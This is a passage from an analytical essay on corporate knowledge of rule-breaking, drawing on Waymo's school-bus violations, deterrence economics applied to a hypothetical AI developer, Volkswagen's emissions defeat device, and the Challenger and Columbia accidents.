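The GM switch was a physical part with a weakness that engineers could measure. Weaknesses are harder to measure in software built by machine learning, in which developers train a system on examples rather than write out every instruction. The maker may know that the software will sometimes break a rule without knowing when.

Suppose a driverless car breaks a traffic rule once in every 10,000 encounters with some situation, and the fleet meets that situation a million times. The expected number of violations is

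$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 100.$$

If the errors are independent, the probability of no violations at all is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-100} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}.$$

The maker can be virtually certain that the fleet will break the rule at some point, even though the best prediction for any particular encounter is that the car will comply.

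Real errors are not independent, because every car runs the same software and may fail at the same junction each morning. The expected number of violations is still 100, but they come in clusters, so a clean record is more likely than the formula gives. The maker also has to know the rate, and it would need about 30,000 test encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000.

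In "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons argues that knowing an activity will injure someone is usually much less blameworthy than knowing that an act will injure a particular person. A company that builds skyscrapers, for example, can predict that some workers will be hurt however careful it is. One of his reasons is that a small risk becomes a near certainty when it is counted over enough activity. At one violation in 10,000 encounters, the same software has about a 10% chance of at least one violation over a thousand encounters and a 99% chance over 46,000. If near certainty were enough for guilty knowledge, a large company would be guilty even if it were careful, while a careless small company might not be.

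Simons's argument is about harm and applies only partly to breaking rules. A builder who takes proper care breaks no law when a worker falls, whereas each illegal pass of a school bus is itself a violation. But a taxi company with a thousand human drivers is equally sure that some of them will speed this week, and hardly anyone would say it knowingly breaks the law by operating, so certainty alone can't be the test. It seems to matter more whether the maker has identified a specific fault, and whether it could reasonably keep the system out of the situations that trigger it until the fault is fixed.

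### Waymo and the school buses in Austin

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs taxis without human drivers. In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. Texas traffic law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the driver, so this duty fell on Waymo itself, unlike in the case of Tesla's rolling stops.

In September 2025 a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The news prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review footage from its bus cameras. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's lawyers counted 19 violations since August, about 1.5 a week, in a letter to Waymo on 20 November (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of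 Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's own account. Its cars have features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo's engineers identified this in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent fix, which Waymo installed across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to recall the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo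 linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions from it.

The case for a knowing breach between 30 October and 17 November is fairly good. A committee knew about a specific fault, the school district had been citing Waymo for the violations, and cars with the old software were still carrying passengers. It is less clear how senior the people who knew were. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee, Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), described the Safety Board as himself, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives. The recall filing first mentions the Board on 2 December, so under a test like the English one, Waymo might count as knowing a month later than under a test that counts any employee's knowledge.

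The district complained that five violations happened after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that the updates were in place. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported that all 19 violations took place by 14 November. Some cars did not get the updates until 17 November, so the five violations don't prove that the updates failed. But by the district's account, Waymo said the updates were in place before all its cars had them.

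The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Four days later, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. Waymo refused to stop, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its fixes sufficient.

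Waymo's best argument is that its cars are safer than human drivers. Peña testified that, over the same distance in the same cities, they had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians. If Waymo had stopped for eight hours a day, some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, possibly at a greater risk to children. The figures are Waymo's own, though it says it used peer-reviewed methods, and they cover crashes in general rather than around school buses. Peña also told CBS News that Waymo outperforms humans around school buses (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

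Waymo may be better than the average driver at stopping for school buses, but we can't tell from the public numbers. The district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's 19 violations are about 0.3% of that number. Whether that is good or bad depends on Waymo's share of the traffic that meets school buses. In any case, the law has no exception for drivers who are better than average.

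Waymo could also have restricted its cars without stopping them. In 2026, when its cars were having trouble with construction zones, its Field Safety Committee limited freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to a later recall filing published by NHTSA (2026). Waymo had found a cause for the school bus problem and had a fix on the way, so it may have thought a restriction unnecessary. That view was more reasonable in early November than by January.

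By mid-January 2026, Austin's count had reached 24, as School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One of the new cases had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Nobody at Waymo knew at that moment that the car was breaking the law, but the company could still have known that remote workers make this mistake at some rate.

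The August software cannot explain all the violations. Waymo linked only 12 citations to it, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations were not among them. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported nine violations in Atlanta, counting from May 2025.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) quotes the regulator as finding that most incidents happened after November 2025. This is surprising, because Austin counted 19 incidents before the fix was complete and five in the next two months. NHTSA presumably has cases that the early counts missed, or is counting a different set. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*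 (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

The NTSB is investigating separately, and in January it expected to need 12 to 14 months. It has no enforcement power (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Neither agency had announced a conclusion by 20 November 2026.

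What Waymo knew after the fix depends on how many times its cars met stopped school buses, a number it has not made public. NHTSA asked for this number for each car in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo has said only that its cars handle "thousands" of such encounters a week nationwide. If that meant 5,000, Austin's 1.5 violations a week alone would put the national rate during the autumn at no less than three in 10,000 encounters. Waymo can make the same calculation with the real figures, before and after each software release.

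## Breaking the rule because it pays

The simplest explanation for knowingly breaking a rule is that it is profitable. Fixing the system takes time and money, the regulator may never find out, and the fine may be small. In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz used the term "amoral calculator" for a company that breaks a rule when the profit from doing so is larger than the likely punishment.

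Kagan and Scholz thought many violations had other causes, and described two more kinds of firm. A "political citizen" generally believes in obeying the law but may defy a rule it considers unreasonable. An "organisationally incompetent" firm means to comply but fails because its managers supervise people badly or lose track of what the rules require. OceanGate, which argued publicly that outside certification slowed innovation, looks much like the political citizen. General Motors, in the early years of its ignition switch defect, looks incompetent. A regulator needs to know which kind of firm it is dealing with, because a larger fine should deter a calculating firm but may only antagonise a political citizen, and does little to change a firm that hasn't noticed it is breaking the rule.

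### When a breach pays

The underlying economics is older. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that someone commits an offence if they expect to get more out of it than out of any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. If $Y$ is the income from the offence, $f$ the money value of the punishment and $p$ the chance of conviction, the offender's expected utility is

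$$E[U] = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y).$$

Now suppose that a company cares only about its average profit, so that $U$ is simply money. Let $g$ be what it gains by releasing a system now instead of after a repair, $p$ the chance that a regulator catches and sanctions it, $F$ the fine, and $L$ its other losses if that happens, such as departing customers and lawsuits. With $Y = g$ and $f = F + L$, the expected profit from the breach is $g - p(F + L)$. Breaking the rule therefore pays when

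$$g > p(F + L).$$

This assumes the company keeps the gain even if the regulator catches it breaking the rule, and it leaves out the cost of an accident, which can happen whether or not a regulator is watching.

Only the product of $p$ and the losses matters here, so a 10% chance of losing $100 million deters as well as a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Becker showed that, because catching offenders is expensive, society would do best to catch very few and punish them very heavily if offenders were indifferent to risk. He also noted that people with experience of the courts thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the severity of the punishment, which in his model would mean that offenders like taking risks. Punishing a few offenders very heavily is often impossible anyway, because legislatures cap fines.

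### An AI developer with $40 billion in revenue

Suppose a frontier developer has annual revenue of $40 billion, and its new model fails a legal safety requirement that would take two weeks to fix. Suppose also that selling the model during those two weeks would raise revenue by 1%. Two weeks' revenue is about $1.54 billion, so $g$ is about $15 million. The example also assumes a 10% chance of a sanction and, to begin with, that $L$ is zero. The fines below match the maximums in California's SB 53, which apply per violation, and in the European Union's AI Act.

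| Maximum fine | Revenue time needed to pay it | Expected cost at $p = 0.1$ | Chance of a fine above which the breach stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 13 minutes | $0.1 million | None, since even a certain fine is smaller than the gain |
| 3% of turnover ($1.2 billion) | 11 days | $120 million | About 1.3% |

Under the lower ceiling, better detection would change nothing unless the regulator could count at least 16 separate violations. Under the higher ceiling, the breach costs nearly eight times what it earns, but this depends on the regulator catching more than about one breach in 80, which is not guaranteed. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has the resources to visit fewer than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces it covers, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). A regulator could visit every frontier developer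 because there are so few, but a visit helps only if the inspectors can tell that a model fails the requirement.

The assumed gain is a guess and may well be too low. If the new model raised revenue by 10% instead of 1%, $g$ would be about $154 million and the breach would be profitable even under the higher ceiling. Skipping safeguards also saves money directly. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in August 2026 that tighter security for testing and training its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

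Other losses could reverse the answer under the lower ceiling. With a 10% chance of a sanction, $L$ would have to be about $153 million, less than a day and a half of revenue. A developer could lose that much if a few large business customers left or a court took the model off the market for two days. But $L$ may be close to zero, for instance if customers don't care about the rule or think competitors are no better.

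This arithmetic is about incentives, and it is a good reason to worry about a $1 million ceiling. It isn't evidence that any developer has broken a rule for money, because the numbers are the same for a developer that would never consider a breach and for one that releases a faulty model by mistake. Showing that someone acted on such an incentive takes evidence of what people said and did. The best-documented example comes from the car industry.

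### Volkswagen's defeat device

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three US crimes over its diesel cars. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* sets out the facts the company admitted. To protect health, US law limited how much nitrogen oxide a new car could emit, and nobody could sell a car without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency. Stricter limits took full effect with the 2007 models. Supervisors in engine development realised that they could not design a diesel that met these limits and attracted enough American buyers. Selling diesels in the United States was an important strategic goal for the company, so the supervisors had their staff write software to cheat the emissions test.

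The official emissions test runs a car through a published driving pattern on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the car run in place. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and switched the car into a mode that met the limits. On the road, the car ran in a different mode and sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Under US law, such a feature is a "defeat device".

Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had its own version of the software for larger engines. These cars inject a urea solution into the exhaust to reduce nitrogen oxides, and the software injected less of it in ordinary driving. That allowed longer intervals between services and a smaller tank, which left more room for luggage. The documents show that Audi's staff thought both would help sell the cars.

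Many people knew about the cheating. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's existing software was pure test-cheating and could "absolutely not" go into the American cars in that form. That autumn, engineers raised objections with the head of the department. After a briefing on the device in November, he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

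In 2012, parts began to fail in some cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two more supervisors using a document showing how the software worked, and each supervisor told them to destroy it. The engineers then refined the device so that it also checked whether the steering wheel was turning, because the wheel isn't turned during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new software in cars already on the road and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

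Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014, when two of the three cars they tested on the road emitted up to about 40 times the limit. On 28 April that year, staff gave a supervisor responsible for product safety a presentation on the findings. It included the fines per vehicle that Volkswagen might face if regulators discovered the device. Supervisors decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate, and did so until August 2015, when an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that the cars behaved differently during tests.

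The plea does not establish that Volkswagen's Management Board knew, because the supervisors in it all ranked below the board. But several senior people each knew how the software worked, what the law required, that the cars broke it, and that Volkswagen was selling them, so there is no need to combine what different employees knew.

Volkswagen agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. It had already committed about $11 billion to compensating customers and offsetting the pollution, more than twice the fine and penalties combined. The scheme covered about 590,000 cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, so Volkswagen's total losses were roughly $26,000 a car. If it had earned an illustrative $2,000 on each car, the fraud would have been worthwhile only if the chance of detection was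 below about 8%.

Nobody at Volkswagen could have known these totals in 2006, and even a good lawyer might have estimated them badly. Federal sentencing guidelines set a minimum fine of about $17 billion. Prosecutors took off roughly a fifth for cooperation and then credited the $11 billion against the fine. The company could afford what remained, since it had $33 billion in cash (Los Angeles Times, 2017).

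The same article quotes a prosecutor, John Neal, calling the fraud a "calculated offense". It was certainly deliberate, but there is less evidence that anyone calculated whether it would pay. The statement of facts describes a commercial trade-off in 2006 and an estimate of possible fines eight years later. It doesn't mention anyone estimating the chance of detection or comparing fines with profits.

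The supervisors' interests may also have differed from Volkswagen's. A manager ordered to produce a diesel for the American market might have damaged his career by admitting that the engine could not pass, while any fine would fall mainly on shareholders. The Justice Department also indicted six executives and employees. The prospect of prison may deter such a manager more than a fine on the company, but the condition above does not include it.

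### Whether fines and inspections deter

If companies weigh gains against sanctions, heavier punishment or more frequent inspection should reduce breaches. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research on this in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. They found 265 eligible studies of corporate offending, on subjects including pollution, price-fixing and workplace safety. Because the studies varied so much, they calculated separate averages for different kinds of intervention and research design.

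Of 25 average effects, 16 pointed towards less offending, but only four were statistically significant, and none of those concerned punishment alone. Ten studies of punishment and company offending at a single point in time found an average correlation of 0.083 in the direction of deterrence (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.18). Two studies that followed companies over time pointed slightly the other way. For inspections and other regulatory policies, eight studies comparing groups of companies found a significant deterrent effect on average, but 18 correlational studies found none.

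Combinations of measures did better, with small but significant effects on both individuals and companies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016) reached much the same conclusions from 80 effect sizes in 58 studies.

This doesn't prove that punishment fails. Most of the averages rest on fewer than ten studies, and most of those studies could not separate cause from effect. Regulators tend to target the worst offenders, so heavily punished companies may have more violations even if punishment works. Studies can also make inspections look more effective than they are. Injuries at a workplace usually fall after a sudden peak, so an inspection prompted by the peak may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

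Random selection deals with both problems. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the researchers found no sign that it reduced employment or sales.

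The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make companies keep better injury logs, which can make it look as if inspections cause injuries. The reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, according to Levine's 2012 testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

A much larger trial by the same researchers gave a weaker result. It covered 13,251 workplaces in a federal inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. If inspections did nothing, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result just missed the usual standard of statistical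 significance.

Yet *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each OSHA inspection reduces serious injuries by 9% over five years. Part of the gap may arise because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces and visited 24% of those not selected, which would make the 3% figure too low. Inspections probably reduce injuries by between 3% and 9%.

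We still can't learn much from these trials about firms that calculate whether breaking a rule pays. The trials measure what happens after an inspection, whereas a calculating firm responds to the threat of one. Levine told Congress that his study could not measure the effect of that threat. An inspector may also reduce injuries just by pointing out a hazard, which would help an incompetent firm more than a calculating one. Levine estimated that an inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 in injury costs over five years. A company good at maximising profit would presumably have saved much of that money without an inspector's help. However, the estimate relies partly on a survey of executives and does not subtract the cost of the improvements.

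Better evidence on threats comes from a study of publicity. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules, using a cutoff to choose the cases. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used that cutoff to isolate the effect of the publicity. After a press release, other companies within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect.

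The neighbouring companies changed their behaviour without being fined or inspected themselves. Johnson's evidence suggests that they wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers, which would be part of $L$. This is probably the strongest support for the calculator account in this research, but it comes from local employers and may not apply to a company with customers all over the world.

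### The missing calculation

Critics of this account point out that investigators rarely find a document in which a company weighs a fine against a profit. The most famous supposed example, the Ford Pinto memo, was about something else. AGAIR had a commercial reason to fly high, but none of the emails described in the accident report compares the savings with a penalty. If such calculations were the usual cause of knowing breaches, investigators who have read years of internal messages would probably find them more often.

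Defenders of the theory usually reply that companies seldom write such a calculation down, because it would be ruinous in court. The Volkswagen case gives this some support. Two supervisors ordered engineers to destroy a document, and employees kept deleting files even after the company had admitted the fraud in September 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times. But if a missing document supports the theory as well as a surviving one does, no investigation could ever count against it.

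Becker's version is easier to defend than the one Kagan and Scholz described, because he said he assumed only that people respond to benefits and costs, not that they have perfect knowledge or calculate quickly. A manager who has never estimated the chance of a fine may still take more care after seeing a neighbouring company in the news, and may be more reluctant to delay a release when the delay is expensive.

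The stronger claim is that people recognise a breach, work out that it pays and go ahead. This needs direct evidence, which is incomplete even for Volkswagen. The claim also holds only if the people involved still see the breach as a breach. Diane Vaughan's rival account is that they have often come to regard it as acceptable, in which case they would see no reason to weigh it against a fine.

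## How a known violation comes to be accepted

Vaughan developed her account by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at NASA, the US space agency, and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that gas was damaging the seals in these joints. Vaughan calls the way they got used to the damage the *normalisation of deviance*. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, states that what was "deviant or anomalous incrementally became redefined as normal".

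NASA set the requirements for the seals itself and no outside regulator enforced them, so knowingly violating them did not breach a legal requirement. But investigators collected an unusually full set of documents, which shows year by year how people came to accept the violation.

### How damage became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and putty was meant to keep burning gas away from both. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected gas to touch the rings. By that standard, any burn mark meant that the design wasn't working.

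A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under load instead of closing. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, warned that the backup ring could lose contact with the metal. In January 1979 they called Thiokol's defence of the joint "completely unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered, and the design did not change.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody reported the erosion to the top-level review before the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

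NASA required most shuttle systems to be "fail-safe", which meant that the shuttle could still end the mission safely after one failure. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. The joint therefore broke the fail-safe rule, and in March 1983 NASA waived the rule for it, days before the next launch. Two officials told investigators that the purpose of the waiver was to let that launch go ahead, though the official who signed it denied this.

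NASA had waived the requirement for the joint to have a backup, but managers still believed that the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases. A readiness review in February 1985 gave the backup as a reason for tolerating damage to the primary ring.

Damage reappeared in February 1984. This time Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Marshall concluded in its tracking record that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". More importantly, erosion was now permitted up to a limit, although the original design had allowed none.

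The damage also became more common. From that flight on, technicians checked the main joints after assembly with higher-pressure air, which blew holes in the putty and gave the gas a path to the rings. Damage had affected the main joints on one of the first nine flights, and it now affected them on more than half of flights. Both organisations knew the higher pressure was connected to the damage, but they kept it because a lower-pressure check could miss a ring that wasn't sealing.

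In June 1985 engineers examined a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas had begun to erode the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a *launch constraint*, a formal block that should hold until someone resolves the problem or shows that it won't recur. He then waived it for six consecutive flights. He reasoned that the lower-pressure leak check had missed a bad seal in that joint and that the higher-pressure check would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked him why anyone still trusted the erosion calculation for the main joints after it had failed for the nozzle.

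By the time of Challenger's last launch, the launch constraint no longer appeared in the records. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, requested closure of the O-ring problem while he was still working on a repair, and later explained, "Because I was asked to do it." The tracking system showed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy called the entry an error.

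### The teleconference

On 27 January forecasters predicted temperatures well below freezing at the launch site. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, compared sealing with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

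Mulloy disputed their reading of the data. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour. During the break, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. The joints were at about 31°F the next morning.

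Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. He said he realised only days later that this had been reversed that night, when "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

The switch mattered because the evidence was inconclusive, as Boisjoly admitted when asked to quantify his concern. Inconclusive evidence is enough to stop a launch when engineers must prove it safe, but not when they must prove it unsafe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have fully proved the danger. Five of the six main joints held, so a "proof" that all six would fail would have been wrong.

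### What 24 safe flights could show

All 24 earlier shuttle flights had come back. Suppose that each had the same chance $p$ of ending in the loss of the shuttle, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights is then $(1-p)^{24}$. The usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a record this good would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{24} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.117$$

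The shuttle's first 24 flights without a loss could not rule out a loss rate of one in nine. Ruling out a rate of 1% would have taken 299 flights without a loss. The true risk was probably much lower than one in nine, and the programme eventually lost two of its 135 flights, about 1.5%. But a programme with that loss rate would get through its first 24 flights without a loss about 70% of the time, so its managers would usually see nothing wrong. Feynman compared relying on past success to Russian roulette, in which surviving each turn makes the next seem safer.

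The formula is also valid only if all the flights are alike, and none of the 24 had been nearly as cold as Challenger's. Before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had O-ring damage and saw no pattern. They left out the flights without damage. When the commission included those, the pattern was obvious. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 inspected flights at 66°F or above (a twentieth lost its boosters at sea). If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff was chosen after seeing the data.

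The managers had taken the undamaged flights as evidence that the shuttle was safe, but they left those flights out of the one comparison where including them would have shown the danger.

### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Before that flight, NASA had flown 87 shuttle missions since Challenger without a loss. The same formula gives an upper bound of 3.4% on the chance of a loss per flight.

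A design requirement prohibited the shuttle from shedding debris that could endanger it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that foam had nevertheless come off since the first flight. Because crews kept landing safely and technicians could repair the damaged heat tiles, NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. Days after the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it". Vaughan observes in *System Effects* that someone in his position could have said the same about O-rings before the 1986 Challenger accident.

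She also explains why the warnings in both cases had so little effect. Flights with little or no damage often followed flights with damage, which suggested that a fix had worked. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again. Thiokol, for example, blamed some of the O-ring damage of January 1985 on the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Other incidents happened so often that they seemed part of normal operation.

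Columbia is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because Vaughan was on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter comparing the accidents. Still, the foam strikes and the decisions to keep flying are on record regardless of who wrote it. The board proposed that an independent technical authority, rather than the programme, decide on waivers.

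### Structural secrecy

NASA had a four-level review before each launch, and none of the levels stopped the flights. Vaughan attributes this to *structural secrecy*, which she defines as how "organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness" from the people responsible for oversight. Senior officials could not run their own tests, so they relied on analysis from the project they were reviewing, and each level based its approval on that of the level below.

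In February 1985, a Marshall review received an 18-page briefing on O-ring damage, including the effect of cold. The top-level review later received a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. NASA's safety staff didn't help, because they depended for funding and authority on the organisation they were supposed to check. The commission found that nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference.

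Vaughan's claim that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and differed only over the risk is probably too strong. NASA's chief engineer testified that he would have insisted on a redesign in 1982 if he had known that the backup ring was unreliable. He had an obvious reason to say so afterwards, but someone could easily have heard that gas was scorching the rings without hearing that the backup was unreliable. Headquarters had less excuse after August 1985, when it received a briefing that the commission considered detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight.

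Structural secrecy also explains little about the night before the launch. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, recommended warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, but Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. At about 11:30 p.m., Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to tell him that bad weather at sea might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings.

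Mulloy said in his defence that he had nothing to report, because the written launch criteria covered the weather in the recovery area but set no limit for the temperature of the joints. Aldrich thought the programme's rules clearly required managers to pass critical problems up to him. If Mulloy was sincere, he followed a checklist and left out a critical problem because it wasn't listed. But Aldrich didn't find out because two people who spoke to him by telephone didn't tell him.

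### Mistake or misconduct

The Rogers Commission blamed flawed decision-making. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to please a major customer. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, says the commission concluded that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Only the first of those accusations, that managers had known, describes a knowing violation.

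Vaughan first suspected misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that, from the commission's report, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers". In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she explains that she changed her mind thirteen months into her research, when she checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions had followed the rules. She concluded that the disaster was a "mistake, not misconduct". For her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she worked through records that included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

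Her discovery is strong evidence against the view that the managers simply ignored the rules. It is weaker evidence that they behaved well, because a procedure that lets one manager impose a launch constraint and then waive it six times is easy to comply with. The commission also said that NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme level, and that Marshall hadn't done so.

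Parts of Boisjoly's testimony are harder to fit into Vaughan's account. In July 1985 he had warned Lund in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the night of the teleconference, by his account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching, before or after the break, and he and a colleague argued until it was clear that nobody was listening. So some of the people closest to the seals had not come to see the danger as normal. However, Boisjoly also told the commission that he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions, "normal being within the data base we had". This strongly supports Vaughan, because it shows that by 1986 even the most determined objector was defending a limit of 53°F on a joint whose designers had expected no damage at any temperature.

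Normalisation can explain why a warning sounds weak to the person who hears it, but it does not excuse that person from dealing with it. "Mistake" seems a fair word for how most of the people who were warned acted up to 1984. The word is harder to defend after June 1985, because the erosion calculation had failed and Mulloy had judged the problem serious enough to block launches.

The excuse is probably weakest for Thiokol's managers, who knew their engineers still objected. Marshall's managers heard Thiokol change its recommendation, and when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody on the call spoke up.

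### Telling drift from calculation

People who drift into a violation should leave different evidence from people who work out that it pays.

| What to look for | Drift | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the violation | Open, with technical reasons | Few, false or destroyed |
| When the limit moves | After damage that caused no accident | When compliance gets expensive or detection unlikely |
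| Other dangers | People stop for the ones they recognise | People stop only when it pays |
| Response to a warning | An argument about the data | An argument about exposure and penalties |

NASA's files mostly fit drift. Engineers wrote down the erosion and their reasons for accepting it, and Vaughan notes that NASA halted flights to repair faults it saw as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. Volkswagen's files fit calculation better, because supervisors ordered a document destroyed and discussed possible fines. Some evidence fits either explanation. A waiver signed days before a launch might be routine paperwork or a way to protect the schedule, and someone writing a summary might leave out an awkward detail in haste or on purpose.

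Drift should look different when the requirement is a law. NASA could waive its own rule, which kept its paperwork in order. A company can't waive an oxygen regulation, so if its staff drift, the regulation stays in force but people stop mentioning it. AGAIR's emails before the Cloncurry crash seem to fit this pattern, since they never mention the oxygen rule.

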